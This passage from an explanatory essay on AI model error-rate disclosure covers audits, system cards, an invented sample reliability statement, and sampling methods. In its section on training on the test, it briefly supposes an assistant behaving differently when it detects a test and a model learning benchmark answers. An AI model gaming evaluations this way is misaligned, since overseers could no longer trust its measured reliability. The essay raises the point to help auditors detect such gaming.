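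Readers of the Pieces advertisement most needed the definition and method, but an audit can replace them. A hospital that learns only that an auditor has approved "less than 1 per 100,000" still doesn't know whether the 100,000 are claims or summaries. It would be better to require an audit as well as the definition and method.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has brought a similar case. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, although independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing. According to the complaint, Workado had trained the tool to work only on academic writing. An AI assistant's accuracy figure can mislead in the same way if it is based on a narrow set of questions.

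This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason not to publish reliability figures, especially if their results are poor. A company risks a lawsuit if it publishes a wrong figure, but much less if it publishes nothing. Large customers can fix part of the problem. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a product without an audited error rate. People who use free assistants lack that bargaining power, so a general duty to publish would probably have to come from the law.

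### Notices, system cards and outside audits

Most users get only a notice that the assistant may make mistakes. Its advantage is that everyone sees it, whereas few people read a system card. But the notice usually has the same wording whether the user asks about museum dates or medicine doses. China's standard goes slightly further by requiring services to disclose their limitations in an easily visible place, but it doesn't require them to disclose an error rate.

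Courts have not given notices much weight either. The Munich court found Google's disclaimer insufficient. In the mushroom case, the judges refused to require a warning because the publisher would first have had to check the book. That reasoning is less convincing for an AI company that already measures how often its assistant is wrong and could put the result in the notice.

System cards include figures on factual errors. The companies that write them have the best evidence, because they can see what people ask, but they also choose what to publish. OpenAI measured errors in typical conversations for GPT-5.2 and in user-flagged conversations for GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't compare the two cards to see how the error rate in typical conversations changed.

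Outside auditors choose their own questions and have no product to defend, although some, like Oumi, sell checking tools. Their main handicap is that they can't see real conversations, which made it easy for Google to dismiss Oumi's results as unrepresentative.

An outside auditor should draw a random sample of answers from the company's own records, after the company has removed personal details, and check them. Because users would already have received these answers, the company could not prepare for the test and would find it harder to claim that the questions were unrepresentative.

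Privacy is the strongest objection to this arrangement. People tell assistants about their illnesses and debts, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. The auditor could work on the company's premises and take away only the verdicts. The company could also limit the sample to users who have agreed to take part, but it should then publish the share who agreed, since people with sensitive questions may be more likely to refuse.

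The company would probably pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The two should therefore agree in advance on the dates, the sample size and the definition of an error, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is. Otherwise a company could commission five audits and publish the best. A regulator could also regrade a few hundred of the answers from time to time, which would cost much less than repeating the audit and would give the auditor a reason to be careful.

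### A sample reliability statement

A published statement doesn't have to be long. The product and all the figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Statement (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Product and version | ExampleChat 4.2, free version, with web search |
| Dates | Answers from 1 to 30 September 2026; results published 20 October |
| Question source | 3,000 factual questions in English, which an outside auditor drew at random from users' conversations |
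| Unit | One answer, which counts as wrong if it contains at least one false or outdated claim |
| Abstentions | 240 questions (8%) |
| Errors found | 120 (4.0% of questions) |
| Judge accuracy | Two specialists read each answer, and a third confirmed every error. They found 160 of 200 known errors that the auditor had mixed in (80%) |
| Estimated error rate | 5.0% of questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 6.0% |
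| Serious errors | 3 found, meaning errors that could injure someone or cost them more than $1,000. The true rate is probably below 0.4% |
| Human comparator | Librarians with web search but no AI had 15 minutes each for 1,000 of the same questions. They got an estimated 6.0% wrong and left 15% unanswered. ExampleChat got 5.0% of these questions wrong |

The headline figure includes an estimate of the errors the specialists missed. They found 80% of the known errors and 120 errors in real answers, so the estimated total in real answers is 150 (120 ÷ 0.8), or 5.0% of 3,000. The interval allows for chance in both the sample and the measured detection rate.

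The known errors have to be real ones from earlier answers, because the tests on Japanese newspaper articles showed that invented errors are easier to spot.

To judge how far to trust an answer they have already received, readers can divide the 150 errors by the 2,760 questions that ExampleChat answered, which gives 5.4%. The statement has to include the number of abstentions so that readers can make this calculation. That number also helps them detect when a company has reduced its error rate mainly by making its assistant decline more questions.

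The comparison doesn't support advertising ExampleChat as more accurate than a librarian. Suppose that on the 1,000 shared questions, the specialists found 30 that only the librarians got wrong and 22 that only ExampleChat got wrong. After correction for missed errors, ExampleChat is ahead by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.8, so the librarians may be just as accurate. The comparison is fair only if the specialists didn't know who had written each reply and were equally good at finding errors in both kinds.

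Three serious errors are too few for a reliable estimate of how common such errors are, so the statement should also describe each one. A description of a wrong dose is more useful to a patient than a percentage with a wide margin of error.

### Training on the test

A common objection to published tests is that companies train their models on them. A company can do this deliberately, or its model can learn the questions because someone posted them online. Either way, the score rises more than the assistant's reliability does. The Chinese standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to improve a model and then test it again. If the second test uses the same questions, the score may rise only because the model has learned them.

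Auditors can avoid most of this by drawing new answers from users' conversations for each audit. Outside testers without access to those conversations need a bank of secret questions that they replace regularly. They should ask these questions through ordinary accounts so that the company can't easily recognize the test. Librarians performed differently when they knew they were being tested, and a company could program its assistant to behave differently when it detects a test.

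Outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret answer key. Google's researchers could repair SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it. The testers can solve this by publishing each test after using it and writing a new one for the next round.

Testers can then use the old questions to detect whether a model was trained on them. Suppose a new model gets 2% of the published questions wrong and 6% of the secret ones. That gap would be suspicious if the two sets were equally hard. To check this, the testers could give both sets to an older model whose training ended before they wrote either set. If the older model gets about 8% of each set wrong, the new one has probably learned some of the published answers.

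A company may also correct specific errors after an audit. This helps anyone who asks those questions again, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the assistant has become more reliable on other questions.

### Products that change every week

Companies update assistants so often that a careful audit may describe a version that no longer exists by the time the results come out. Full Fact's daily tests show that outsiders can track an assistant over time, but a small fixed set of questions can't measure its overall error rate.

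A company can combine a large audit every few months with a small sample every week. Suppose the specialists normally find errors in 4% of answers. They would expect about 10 faulty answers in a weekly sample of 250, and the company could agree to investigate at 17 or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, a sample would reach that threshold in roughly one week in 40. If an update doubles the error rate, samples would reach it in about four weeks out of five, so the company would usually discover the problem quickly.

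The weekly sample is much worse at detecting small changes. A rise from 4% to 5% adds only two or three errors to the expected count and could easily go unnoticed for weeks. Even two audits of 3,000 answers each would barely distinguish 4% from 5%, so a company shouldn't present a fall of half a percentage point between them as progress.

The statement should also expire, perhaps after six months or as soon as the company replaces the underlying model. The company could still show the old result next to the new version's name if it made clear that nobody had audited the new version. The 1998 map standard similarly uses different labels for maps that someone has tested and maps made by a method that has worked before.

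### Weak topics behind a good average

ExampleChat's 5.0% could hide much worse results on particular subjects. Here is one way to divide the same 3,000 questions and 120 errors, again with invented figures:

| Topic | Questions | Errors found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 300 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Law, tax and benefits | 150 | 18 | 15.0% |
| News and elections | 450 | 27 | 7.5% |
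| Everything else | 2,100 | 60 | 3.6% |

For someone with a tax question, the 15.0% error rate is more relevant than the 5.0% rate. The company could include it in the assistant's notice, shown only with tax answers, so that users would see that about one in seven such answers contains an error. That would be far more useful than a general warning.

Serious errors can be even more concentrated. If two of the three were about health, the specialists would have found serious errors in 0.7% of health answers, compared with 0.1% of all answers.

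Results by topic are less precise because each sample is smaller. With 150 questions on law, tax and benefits, the true error rate could be from about 10% to 23%. The auditor should draw extra questions on the topics where mistakes do the most harm, then weight the results to get the overall rate. The auditor should also choose the topics before seeing any results. Otherwise the company could hide poor tax results by moving tax into "everything else", where 22 or 23 extra errors among more than 2,000 questions would barely change the rate.

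No auditor can test every topic separately, and companies will prefer to leave out the ones where they expect to do badly. Under the 1998 map standard, if a map combines data of different accuracy and nobody has tested the result, the mapmaker must publish the figure for the least accurate part. An AI company could follow the same rule and publish the figure for its worst measured topic for any subject it hasn't tested. For ExampleChat that would be 15.0%, which would give the company a strong incentive to pay for more testing.
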